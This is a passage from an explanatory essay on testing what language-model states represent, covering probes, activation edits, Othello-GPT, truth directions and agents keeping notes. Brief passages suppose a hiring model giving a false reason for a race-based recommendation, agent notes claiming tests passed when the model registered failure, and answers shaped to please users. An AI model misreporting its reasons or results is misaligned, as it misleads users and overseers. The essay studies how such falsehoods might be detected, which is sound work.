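The network *uses* the information for a given input if ablating it makes the output worse in an expected way. In an example Harding credits to a referee, a network continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If it uses the information that the subject is singular, ablating that information should move both probabilities closer to 50%. If the output instead becomes 99% "was" and 1% "were", it may be worse, but the verb is still singular, so the ablation has presumably damaged something else, such as tense.

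Activations *misrepresent* a property if correcting them improves the output in an expected way. Ablation is therefore most useful on inputs the network gets right, and correction on inputs it gets wrong. When BERT rejects the sentence about John and his waltzes, we would edit the state until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, then check whether BERT becomes more likely to accept the sentence.

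This is a sensible test for misrepresentation, since an improvement is good evidence that the state was wrong. It is too narrow to be a definition, because a state can be false without making the output worse, as with the mapper's detour around a chair that is no longer there.

Harding finds problems with several ways of making the edits. One is to copy in activations from a similar sentence that differs only in the property, but this assumes the network represents the other sentence correctly. Another, *iterative null space projection*, trains a linear probe, removes the directions it relies on, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until linear probes fail. It removes more than ablation requires, so it can damage other properties, and a nonlinear probe may still recover the original property. A third method changes the activations in small steps, each in the direction that most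 improves the probe's answer. Harding suggests adding a penalty for changing the answers of probes for other properties.

### An invented example

Suppose a network judges whether each of 100 sentences is grammatical, and gets 80 right. In 15 of the 20 failures, a probe reads the wrong part of speech for an important word. Researchers edit the state in those 15 cases until the probe gives the true part of speech, and the network's judgement becomes correct in 12 of them. Random changes of equal size to the same 15 states repair 2. (All these numbers are invented.)

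The 80 correct judgements show that the network can do the task fairly well. They give us no evidence about part of speech, because a network could do the task in many ways, but we can try ablation on the sentences it judged correctly.

The 15 wrong readings link the state to the failures only if the probe misreads a smaller share of the other 80 sentences. If it misreads 60 of them, the error rate is 75% in both groups and there is no link, but if it misreads only 4, the link is strong. Even a strong link is only a correlation, because a strange sentence might cause errors in both the network and the probe.

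The 12 repairs are evidence that the wrong state caused those failures, provided that the probes for other properties barely moved. They also make it less likely that the probe misread a correct state. The 3 unrepaired cases may have a second fault, or the decoder may read the state in a way the probe missed. The 5 failures with a correct reading need another explanation. On this evidence, a false part of speech accounts for at most 12 of the 20 failures.

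The random change repaired 2 sentences. There are only two possible judgements, so any disturbance will sometimes turn a wrong one into a right one. If those 2 sentences are among the 12 that the real correction repaired, then only the correction repaired the other 10, and the random change repaired none that the correction missed. If the two kinds of edit were equally effective, the probability of all 10 favouring the correction would be 1 in 1,024.

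However, all 12 might be grammatical sentences that the network had rejected, and an edit that made it accept everything would also fix those. The researchers should therefore include ungrammatical sentences that the network wrongly accepted and check that the correction makes it reject them. They should also give a false part of speech to some sentences that the network judged correctly, which ought to produce new mistakes.

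### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs all over the board.

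In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small eight-layer language network, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves such as "E3, D6". They trained it only to predict the next move, without giving it the rules, the board layout or the disc colours. Its top prediction was illegal about 93% of the time before training, and 0.01% of the time after training on 20 million games of random legal moves.

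To find out whether the network had memorised games, the researchers trained it again without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but on ordinary test games the network still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time. Other openings can lead to some of the missing positions, so the training games may still have included those positions. But the training games included no sequence of moves starting at C5, so memorised sequences cannot explain the result.

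Yetman concludes that the network is not a look-up table. But he warns that behaviour alone never proves that a system has a representation, so we need to look inside the system. For example, a driver might find a school without a map by taking every right turn.

Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each square to predict whether it was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate above 20% at every layer. Slightly larger, nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so the low error rate depended heavily on what the network had learned.

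They then edited the activations until the probes' output for one square changed to a different colour, and checked which moves the network now predicted. For example, if the edited board had ten legal moves, they took the network's ten most likely moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing. They compared this count with the one they got without editing the activations.

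| Edited board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable in a legal game (1,000 cases) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Not reachable in a legal game (1,000 cases) | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The unreachable boards are especially good evidence, because no memorised game could have supplied the right moves for them. Comparing these edits with random ones would add little, since a random edit would be very unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves for the intended board. Li and colleagues had to edit several layers. When they changed a disc's colour at only one layer, the next could restore the original, probably because it still had access to unedited activations from earlier moves.

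In Harding's terms, these were modify interventions. They gave the network a state that was false of the game it had just read, and its moves were those that would be legal if that state were true. So the researchers produced misrepresentations on purpose. A further test would be to correct errors that arise naturally. Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 112,000 championship games, and its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time, so those mistakes would be good ones to try correcting.

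### What later work changed

Because linear probes failed, Li and colleagues inferred that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and it represents each disc as *mine* (belonging to the player about to move) or as the opponent's. The direction for *mine* corresponds to black discs on one turn and white discs on the next, so the signal available to a linear probe for black reverses each turn.

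When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to label squares *mine*, *yours* or *empty*, accuracy rose to 99.6%, from about 75% with black and white labels. They could then edit the model's representation of the board by adding a vector to the activations at each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit, and emptying a square left an average of 0.02.

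This changes what we should say the state represents. It had looked like a complicated code for *black disc here*, but it turned out to be a simple code for *my disc here*. Li and colleagues' edits still worked because, on any given turn, changing a disc's colour also changes its owner. Edits can therefore succeed without showing which of two closely related contents a state has.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the board representation explains only part of how the network finds legal moves. If the network works out legal moves from the board, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. But from around the thirtieth move of the game, the correct moves often appeared first. Most of the few empty squares left late in the game are legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet editing the represented board in late positions still changed the network's predicted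 moves correctly, with an average of 0.112 errors. The network therefore seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves.

Researchers have since tried smaller and larger networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board even from a network with a single layer, and describes edits at one layer instead of several. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of model on the game, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and compared their internal states using tools developed for matching words across languages. The paper presents its results as more direct evidence that such models learn the board. Similar states in different networks suggest that the first result was not a fluke, but we would still have to edit each network's state to show that the network uses it.

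### Swapping a spider for an ant

A network that only plays Othello is convenient to test because we know every fact it could represent, but a commercial language model deals with almost any subject. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports interventions on several of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

The *Jacobian lens*, named after the table of rates of change that it uses, measures how small changes to the activations at each layer affect what the model writes at that point and later, averaged over a thousand texts. For every word in the vocabulary, this gives a direction that tends to make the model more likely to write that word. The lens picks out directions by their effects, whereas an ordinary probe is trained on labelled examples and finds whatever correlates with a property.

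One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens found it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the activations' components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this with 50 prompts that each required an unstated intermediate step. After the swap, the model's top answer was the one that fit the new concept in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "ant" direction might have worked only because it also contained a little of "6", so they also tried swapping the answers directly. To work, the concept swap had to be made earlier than the answer swap, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This supports the view that the model first identifies the animal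 and then retrieves its number of legs.

They also built a more ordinary probe by averaging the activations from prompts that implied the same concept. About 10–15% of such a probe's variance lay along a small set of lens directions. Over 90 prompts, swapping that part gave the new answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they held the lens part fixed, the 28% fell to 6%. So most of a probe's variance may have very little effect on the answer, even when the probe has found the right concept.

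The clearest case of a state carrying information that a task doesn't use involved passages in Spanish. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations while the model read a question about the passage. The model then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence among the Spanish ones. Over eight passages, the lens found the name of the language about equally often in all these tasks, but the swap affected only some of them, so the model must get the language from some other state for the rest.

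The lens can also miss information. When the model was asked to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, but the lens found no numbers. They appeared only when a question required the model to count the characters. The method is limited to concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and Gurnee and colleagues call it approximate and incomplete. Outsiders can't repeat the main experiments because Anthropic does not publish the models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* is an attempt to reproduce a small example on an open model.

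### Probes that learn the task

Activations keep most of the information in the input, so a powerful enough probe can compute nearly anything that follows from the input. For example, a simple program can turn a list of Othello moves into a board. If the activations merely preserved the list, a large probe might learn that program, and we would wrongly conclude that the network had computed the board.

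Li and colleagues' comparison with an untrained network is one safeguard. Another is John Hewitt and Percy Liang's *control task*, which gives each word a random label. The labels follow no pattern, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. Harding recommends rejecting any type of probe that can do this, because the decoder presumably doesn't read the activations that way.

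Small probes also help. Yetman compares a probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. An adult can follow any clues the child can, and may succeed where the child gets stuck. Similarly, if a small linear probe can extract information, the decoder probably can too, but the probe's failure proves little. For example, the linear probes for black and white discs failed on a network that represented the board very well. A probe's success shows at most that the decoder *could* use the information, as the Spanish passages illustrate.

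A probe, including one for truth, may also respond to something that only happened to accompany the property in its training sentences. Testing the probe on sentences where only one of the two is present can show which it responds to.

### Edits that push too hard

An edit can move activations to values that no input would normally produce. Harding warns that the network may then behave strangely, and that the effect can grow with each later layer. Yetman describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge and held it at ten times its original value. The model's answers then mentioned the bridge where they otherwise wouldn't have, and even identified the model as the bridge.

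Yetman thinks that patterns like this one appear to meet all his conditions for representing. The experiment shows that the pattern can affect what the model writes about, but it doesn't show what the pattern does at ordinary strength. Amplifying a pattern far beyond its normal strength may give it effects it doesn't normally have. The spider swap is better evidence because it only exchanges two components that are already there and tests for a specific new answer predicted beforehand. When Gurnee and colleagues doubled the strength of some of their swaps, more of them succeeded, but it is harder to rule out abnormal effects with these larger edits.

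Harding suggests using the smallest edit that changes the probe's answer, and comparing it with random edits of the same size. That comparison may be too easy to beat, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions the decoder may be insensitive to most directions. A random edit might then do nothing where any meaningful edit would harm performance. A stricter test would compare the original edit with an equally large edit to another real property, such as tense. Harding also suggests looking at what the next few layers predict instead of the final output, because odd effects then have fewer layers in which to build up.

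Editing one state may also leave the network's answer unchanged because the network can reach the same answer using another state. Yetman suggests rerunning the network on the same input and testing one state at a time. Researchers can then disable both states together.

### One task or many

Even a clear result may hold for only one task. Because Harding stipulates the task, she concludes, for example, that a network represents part of speech when judging grammar, not that it does so in general.

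Yetman objects that tying the verdict to a task makes it much less useful, since a map of Toronto should explain more than one journey. He accepts that this does no serious harm in Harding's experiments, but he doesn't want it in a general account of representation.

Yetman's own conditions still require us to specify tasks, though he is right that we want the more general claim. They require a state to support *robust* behaviour, and he grants that robustness depends on the task and the surroundings. His example is BERT. Researchers found that its predictions of whether one sentence follows from another relied partly on whether the two contained the same words, which works on many standard test sets but fails on one designed to expose it. Yetman also says that a realistic sculpture represents something in a gallery, but not when it is used as a paperweight. So both accounts depend on the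 task, which Harding names in her verdict and Yetman has to consider when he decides what counts as robust.

The general claim needs evidence from several tasks. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" and found that the same edit changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. They tried similar swaps on 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, and the failures were concentrated where the original concept had been only weakly active. These results partly support a general claim about countries but provide little support for one about numbers.

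The Spanish passages show how misleading a single task can be. A researcher who tried the swap only on questions about authors might have concluded that this state is how the model keeps track of the language, or that the state does nothing if they tried it only on continuing the text.

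## Judge what a language model's states are about

The swap of "spider" for "ant" is good evidence that a language model has a state with a specific effect on its answer. We need separate evidence to show that the state represents something, that it is about spiders, and that the model believes the web-spinning animal is a spider. The state might represent only which words people tend to write near "web", and nothing outside the text. It could also be about spiders without being a belief, just as the states that adjust a walker's gait can be about the slope of the path without being beliefs.

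### Could a language model be a look-up table?

A table that pairs each input with an output could in principle produce any finite set of answers, however clever. Yetman takes seriously the possibility that language models work this way, because they have billions of parameters (the adjustable strengths of their connections) and other networks have memorised huge sets of random data. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" sequences from its training text. Yetman points out that this could describe either the model's task, which is to produce likely sequences, or the method it uses. Only a claim about the method would be an alternative to explaining the model's outputs by what it represents.

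The common remark that language models only match patterns has the same ambiguity. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, compares it to describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is true but leaves out where the river runs. Similarly, we can know that engineers trained a network to predict the next word without knowing what the network came to contain.

Yetman cites tests with unfamiliar inputs, including a study of colour names by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick. A colour's RGB code is three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. For example, [255, 165, 0] is orange. Patel and Pavlick gave a model a prompt containing sixty codes and their names, all from a limited part of the spectrum, then asked it to name codes from a different part. The right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time. When they paired codes and names at random, the score was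 13%, which Yetman treats as chance. The 34% may be too low, because a model that answered "wine" got no credit if the listed name was "dark red".

The model might have memorised the codes, since many web pages list them. So Patel and Pavlick also rotated the colours, giving the names new codes but keeping the distances and directions between the colours the same. The model then scored 36%. A memorised table would not help with either the rotated pairs or the random ones, because both sets were new, but the model did well only on the rotated pairs, which preserved the relations between colours. It had apparently learned something from text about how colours relate to each other, and could apply it to an unfamiliar set of codes.

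The model still missed nearly two-thirds of the colours. The study makes the table account very implausible for this task, but it doesn't identify the state responsible. Evidence for particular states has to come from interventions like those on Othello-GPT and the spider state.

Defenders of the table account can appeal instead to *approximate retrieval*, the looser kind of table that groups "kitty" with "kitten". Yetman replies that such a table already contains representations. The same reply works for colours, because a table that handled the rotated codes would have to store which colours are similar. But the program that groups "kitty" with "kitten" represents letter pairs, and we wouldn't conclude from that grouping that it represents cats. So we can reject the table account and still know very little about what the states are about.

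Another objection compares a language model to compression. The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the text on the web, after the image format that saves space by discarding detail. Yetman agrees that predicting text well and compressing it well are closely related, but sees no conflict with representation. A blurry photograph of a dog still represents the dog. According to Kelly, compression keeps the statistical structure of the text but loses the links between particular statements and the evidence for them. A model can therefore produce a correctly formatted reference to an article that doesn't exist.

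A network may also use a table at one time and a more general method at another. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks (on a twelve-hour dial, 9 + 5 = 2). At first the network worked as a table. It memorised its training examples and got all of them right, but did badly on new ones. Much later in training, it developed a method that places the numbers around a circle and adds them there. It then did well on new examples too, and further training removed the memorised answers, so by the end it no longer used a table.

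### Text or the world

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot connect its words to the world. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns to imitate the people who send messages along the cable, but it has never seen anything on land. If somebody then described a new invention, such as a catapult, Bender and Koller think the octopus would not understand the description, because it knows only how people use words.

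Goldstein and Levinstein don't have a firm intuition about the octopus. They would want to know whether it has inner states whose structure matches the catapult's, whether those states influence its predictions, and whether it acquired them because they tracked such things. Their caution seems right, since the story describes only what the octopus hears. An intelligent octopus might work out what sort of object would make people talk that way, much as scientists work out the properties of things too small to see.

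Their positive argument is that representing the world is a good way to predict text. A model continuing a physics textbook will do better if some of its states track physical quantities, so training will tend to select such states. They cite several findings that fit this. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes could read where places are and when events happened from the activations of the Llama-2 models. The representation was the same for cities and landmarks, and it persisted when the prompt was reworded. Researchers at Anthropic found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that were active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, which suggests those features aren't about any particular word.

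Goldstein and Levinstein also report less favourable evidence from Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who tested models on navigation, logic puzzles and Othello. They found that models that performed well could still have rather incoherent representations of the underlying system. Separately, a feature shared by three languages might still be about what people write in all three.

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, takes the opposite view. He argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic production, which its makers define by cleaning the training text and rewarding certain kinds of answer. When we chat with one, we use it to imagine how a conversation of that class would go. He gives three reasons for denying that the model represents the world directly:

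1. The pieces of text that it processes are often not meaningful units. Some models divide "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and parts of words do not stand for parts of things.
2. Its makers trained it on texts. If they had wanted a model of the world, they would have used data from the world.
3. Its makers call it a model of language.

None of these reasons is much evidence about what a state inside the network represents. The letters of "Paris" don't stand for parts of Paris either, yet the word refers to the city, and a state in a later layer could likewise depend on several pieces of text together. The training data contains only text, but the mapper's laser receives only echoes, and its grid is still about furniture. In Goldstein and Levinstein's example, a barometer indicates a coming storm because falling air pressure causes both the reading and the storm, though neither causes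 the other. The name "language model" is evidence of what the makers intended, but they did not design the individual states.

Ruyant, though, asks what the whole model represents for its users. He compares it to a map of Lisbon, which is still a map of Lisbon even if someone misuses it in Brussels. His answer may be right even if Goldstein and Levinstein are right about the model's internal states. Suppose someone forges a ship's log dated 1850. The log is an example of a kind of document, and its readers may know that the voyage never happened. But to write it convincingly, the forger has to think about the tides and winds at sea.

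### How the choice of function decides

When people mostly write the truth, it is hard to tell whether a language model's state is about text or about the world. This is the frog's problem again, with true statements in place of food and written statements in place of dark specks. What people write and what is true differ in some cases. For example, many people have written that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, but it isn't. Suppose a model has a state that makes it answer "yes" when asked whether the wall is visible from there. Whether that state is wrong depends on what it is supposed to help the model do.

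| What the state is supposed to help with | Its content | Is it correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting what people write | People say the wall is visible from the Moon | Yes |
| Giving users true answers | The wall is visible from the Moon | No |
| Getting approval from the people who rate answers | Raters will like this claim | It depends on the raters |

Harding's test for misrepresentation depends on the same choice, because she counts a state as false if correcting it improves the output. If we edit this state until the model answers "no", the model will give more true answers but will be worse at predicting the writing of people who believe the myth. Whether the edit improves the output therefore depends on whether we score truth or prediction.

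A model trained only to predict text can still have states about the world. An astronomy textbook, a pub quiz and a diary by someone who believes the wall is visible all mention the wall in different ways. A network could predict these texts by storing separately what each kind of writer says. It could also store once that the wall is not visible, and combine this with another state for how well informed the writer is. In the second network, the stored fact would be about the wall, because its function is to supply the truth that the network uses to predict what different people will write.

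To test whether a language model's states are about the world or about what people write, we can edit the supposed fact and check the model's predictions for the textbook, the quiz and the diary. If one edit changes all three in the ways that fit each writer, a single state about the world explains the changes best. If each kind of text needs a separate edit, the states are probably about what people write. The swap of France for China is some evidence that the states for countries are about the world, since one edit changed several answers to match. But it didn't separate the truth about countries from what people usually say about them.

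Chatbots also go through a later stage of training, which rewards answers and not only predictions. Whether this stage ties a model's states to the world or to what people believe depends on what was rewarded. If raters checked the answers against the facts, true answers got more reward, and there is some reason to think that a state that survived because of this is about the facts. If raters only rewarded what sounded right to them, the state may be about what sounds right. So the claim that language models represent the world is too general to judge until we name a state and say which stage of training gave it its present role.

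### Four requirements for belief

A person who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella, say so if asked, and infer that the washing is getting wet. Economists and philosophers have ways of measuring such beliefs, for example by offering bets. These ways don't work on a language model, because we can't pay it, and it is doubtful whether it would care about the money. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside the network for an internal mark that separates statements it treats as true from those it treats as false. They give four requirements for counting such a mark as belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

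1. *Accuracy.* On questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, the mark should mostly be right.
2. *Coherence.* The marks should be roughly consistent with one another, and should cover combinations of statements. If "Paris is in France" gets the mark for true, "Paris is not in France" should get the mark for false, and rewording a statement should make no difference.
3. *Uniformity.* The same way of reading the mark should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
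4. *Use.* The model should tend to rely on the mark, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because they want beliefs to help explain why a model succeeds, and true beliefs do that best. They also follow Davidson, who held that we can't begin to interpret a speaker unless we assume that most of the speaker's beliefs about obvious matters are true. A model can still have false beliefs about other questions, because the requirement applies only to settled questions that the model ought to get right.

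A probe that accurately separates true statements from false ones may be detecting something other than truth, because true statements about well-settled matters share many other properties. Most people believe them, and they are easy to check online. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, with impressive results. Their statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but none with "not" in them. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. Guessing would give 50% if half the statements were true.

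Coherence is easier to test, because we don't have to know the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it is either even or odd, so a probe should give those two statements opposite marks. Collin Burns and colleagues trained probes on this kind of consistency without labeling which statements were true, but their probes were also fragile. Coherence alone doesn't single out truth, because many other properties are consistent in this way. What most people in the West believe is fairly consistent, and so is what is true in a novel.

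### Truth probes since the failures

Later researchers looked for signs of truth that still work when a statement is negated. Friedman and Duede (2026) review this work in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They credit Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark with evidence that large enough models have a linear representation of truth. Probes trained on one set of statements also worked on others, and altering the representation changed whether the model treated a statement as true. Friedman and Duede also cite 2025 work by Bao and colleagues suggesting that researchers can overcome many of the earlier difficulties.

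Bürger and colleagues found that the representation has two directions. A *general* direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". A *polarity-sensitive* direction also separates them, but true and false swap sides when the statements are negated. This could mislead a probe trained only on statements without "not", because both directions help with those statements and the probe may simply add them.

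| Statement | General | Polarity-sensitive | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Rome is the capital of France | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Rome is not the capital of France | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The sum separates the first two statements perfectly but can't tell the last two apart, so on negated statements the probe can only guess. If the polarity-sensitive values were larger than the general ones, the probe would get every negated statement wrong. A probe that read only the general direction would get all four right. (In this example, the polarity-sensitive value is just the truth value of the statement with "not" removed. A network might well compute that on the way to the truth of the whole sentence.)

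This suggests that the early failures were due more to faults in the probes than to models not tracking truth. But it doesn't show that the general direction is a belief. Friedman and Duede point out that a probe for what experts widely believe might give nearly the same readings as a probe for truth. They also think a truth direction that a model rarely used would be very unlike anything in our own minds. They conclude that there is no consensus on whether these models have beliefs, and Goldstein and Levinstein also regard the evidence as inconclusive. The requirement of use is the hardest to apply, partly because it is vague. Yetman suggests making it more precise with his own conditions on behaviour and role.

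Karvonen and colleagues trained language models, which they call *activation oracles*, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language, which avoids the search for a direction. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the oracles could handle questions far from their training, and could even detect undesirable behaviour that further training had introduced. But an oracle is itself a capable language model, so the worry about powerful probes is more serious here. If we ask whether the model being studied takes Paris to be the capital of France, the oracle may recover the sentence from the activations and answer from its own knowledge.

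Friedman and Duede's main objection is that a probe can't distinguish belief from *acceptance*, which the philosopher Michael Bratman described as treating something as settled for a practical purpose. During a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, whatever she believes. Beliefs change with the evidence and stay much the same across settings, whereas acceptances change with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede therefore want to study how models behave in many settings before drawing conclusions from their internal states.

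One set of true and false sentences can't settle whether a probe has found a belief, but we can use the probe in many settings. We could ask a model about the shape of the Earth in a geography lesson, then in a story where it plays a flat-earther, and then in a task where a wrong answer would ruin a flight plan. If the reading along the general truth direction stays the same while the answers vary, it looks more like a belief. If the reading changes with the role, it is closer to acceptance, or to a record of what is true in the story.

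### False answers and false states

A model's output can be false for reasons other than a false internal state. Suppose a chatbot says Sydney is the capital of Australia, when the capital is Canberra.

| Why it answered "Sydney" | Its state for the capital | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| It has the fact wrong | Sydney | Correcting the state |
| The program happened to pick an unlikely word | Canberra | Picking again |
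| The user asked it to play an ignorant character | Canberra | Dropping the request |
| The user had insisted that it was Sydney | Canberra | Removing the user's remark |

The second case is specific to language models. As Ruyant explains, the network only gives a score to each possible next piece of text. A separate program turns the scores into probabilities and picks one piece at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks less likely pieces. If "Canberra" has a probability of 90% and "Sydney" 10%, about one answer in ten will be wrong even though nothing inside the network has changed. Looking at the probabilities or asking the question several times is an easy way to catch this.

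To separate the first case from the last two, we need to read the state and then edit it. If a probe reads "Sydney", and changing the state to "Canberra" corrects the answer, the false state caused the false answer. If the probe already reads "Canberra", there is nothing to correct in that state, and we should look at whatever represents the request or the user's opinion. We need to test the probe on other questions first. Otherwise we could say the model was lying whenever its answer differed from the probe's reading, and never find out that the probe was wrong.

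The distinction also bears on a well-known argument against attributing beliefs to language models, which is that small changes in wording can change their answers. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. But they suggest that the model might keep the same belief while giving different answers, perhaps to please the user. How good this reply is depends on whether an internal state stays the same when the answers vary. They also mention that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs. That explanation fits almost any pattern of answers, so it should be a last resort.

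A model's answer about its own reasons can also be false. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a company that uses a language model to interview applicants and recommend whom to hire. The model might base its recommendation on an applicant's race but give the applicant's experience as the reason. All its states about the applicant could still be true. To find the false statement, we would have to compare the explanation with the states that produced the recommendation, for example by editing the state for race and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

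### Take the text away

We moved the dock to see whether the mapper's coordinates guided it without help from its surroundings. For a language model that takes in only text, the surroundings are the text in its current input, which usually includes instructions from the developer and the conversation so far. Each time the model produces a piece of text, it can draw on all the earlier pieces.

Suppose a user writes that her meeting is on Tuesday, and then the organiser moves it to Thursday without telling the model. The model will go on saying Tuesday, much as the mapper drives to the kitchen door, but it may only be looking up the word "Tuesday", which is still in its input. Removing the word would test this, and some chat programs do so by accident, because they pass only the last part of a long conversation to the model. If the remark about Tuesday was in the part they dropped and nobody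 has repeated it, the model can no longer say when the meeting is. For facts learned in conversation, a bare model is in this respect more like the beam-follower than the mapper.

We can make a finer test within a single input. When these models process a word, they can read the activations at earlier words. Suppose the input mentions that a key is in the drawer, goes on for twenty sentences about something else, and ends "Anna finds the key in the". We can block the model from reading the activations at the words about the drawer while it processes the last sentence. If it still answers "drawer", it must have copied the information into a state somewhere later in the text, and that state can guide the answer without the original words. If it fails, it was relying on the activations at the original words. Those activations might still represent the key's location, as the states of someone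 looking at a bagel represent the bagel.

Facts from training are different because the model no longer has access to the text it learned them from. The capital of Kazakhstan was called Nur-Sultan from 2019 until 2022, when it became Astana again. A model whose training text ended in 2021, and which can't search the web, should still answer "Nur-Sultan" today. As with the displaced ants, we can predict the error from when the system last had contact with the condition. But the lasting state is in the network's connections, and the activations that represent the city occur only when a question brings it up. Goldstein and Levinstein compare this to the difference between what a person believes while thinking about something else and what she is thinking now.

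The prompt still has to supply a cue, just as the question about web-spinning animals led the model to its spider state. Decoupling shows that the current input alone doesn't explain the answer, but it doesn't show whether the state is about text or the world, since "Nur-Sultan" was correct both as the name of the city and as a prediction of what people wrote in 2021.

### Agents that keep notes

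An *agent* here is a language model in a program that lets it take actions, such as editing files or browsing the web, over many steps. Goldstein and Levinstein note that current agents accumulate nothing from one session to the next, and they count this against attributing beliefs to agents. But developers can let an agent write notes in a file, and put the file's text into its input at the start of the next session.

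Suppose an agent that maintains a company's software writes the address of the customer database in its notes. In the next session, it connects to that address without searching for the database. No activations existed between the sessions, so the note was the state that linked them. We can repeat the dock experiment here. If someone moves the database, the agent should try the old address first. If an engineer changes the address in the note, the agent should try the changed address, even if no database has ever been there.

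The system that passed the test is the model together with the file, because without the file the model has to search for the database again. Someone could object that the file belongs to the surroundings, like marks a robot might leave on the floor to find its way out of a dead end. There is no sharp line between a system and its surroundings, but it matters who writes and reads the notes. A file that the agent writes, reads, and updates as things change plays the same role as the mapper's memory, while a file written by a user is more like the signs at an airport.

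The words in the note also have a meaning in English, even if no agent ever reads them. That meaning is derived, and it may differ from how the agent uses the note. Suppose the agent writes "done" beside each task as soon as it starts the task, and in later sessions goes back to check every task marked "done". An English reader would call many of these notes false. In the agent's own work, though, "done" seems to mean that the task has begun, and by that standard the notes are correct.

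Letting a model keep notes in a file helps answer one objection to saying that it has beliefs. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that we have a belief only if we are able to change it in response to strong evidence against it, and a model's connections normally stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still adjust to evidence within a conversation. That adjustment disappears when the conversation ends, unless the model records it in the file. Notes can therefore make a system's states last longer, but they can also contradict each other, or record that tests passed when a state inside the model registered that they failed.

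If the agent gets no reply at the old address, it might search for the database, find it, and rewrite the note. Like the mapper's corrections to its grid, this rewrite would be evidence that the note was about where the database is now, not only where it used to be.

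## Decide what a positive result entitles you to say

When the agent finds the database and rewrites its note, we call the old address false. Someone could accept all the evidence for that description and still ask whether the address was actually false, or whether calling it false is only a useful way to describe what happened. Philosophers disagree, and we can compare their answers on a single result. The mapper drives to an empty corner because its stored coordinates place the dock there, and it drives to the bathroom when an engineer changes them.

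### Realism about content

*Realists* hold that a state has its content whether or not anyone finds it useful to say so. Bielecka and Miłkowski argued for this view with the example of Alice, who is waiting for a bus that has been cancelled. An opponent could grant that Alice has a false belief but deny that any particular state in her head is false, so Bielecka and Miłkowski add a case in which the person has no relevant belief. People can learn to hold back a movement in response to a signal they don't notice because an experimenter has masked it. Suppose Bob fails to hold back at first and then improves. He can't have corrected a belief about the signal, because he didn't know there was one. They conclude that a mechanism inside him misrepresented the situation and then corrected the error.

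Bob's improvement alone doesn't prove this, because negative feedback is not enough by their own standard. Something in him would also have to check whether the mechanism's states are accurate.

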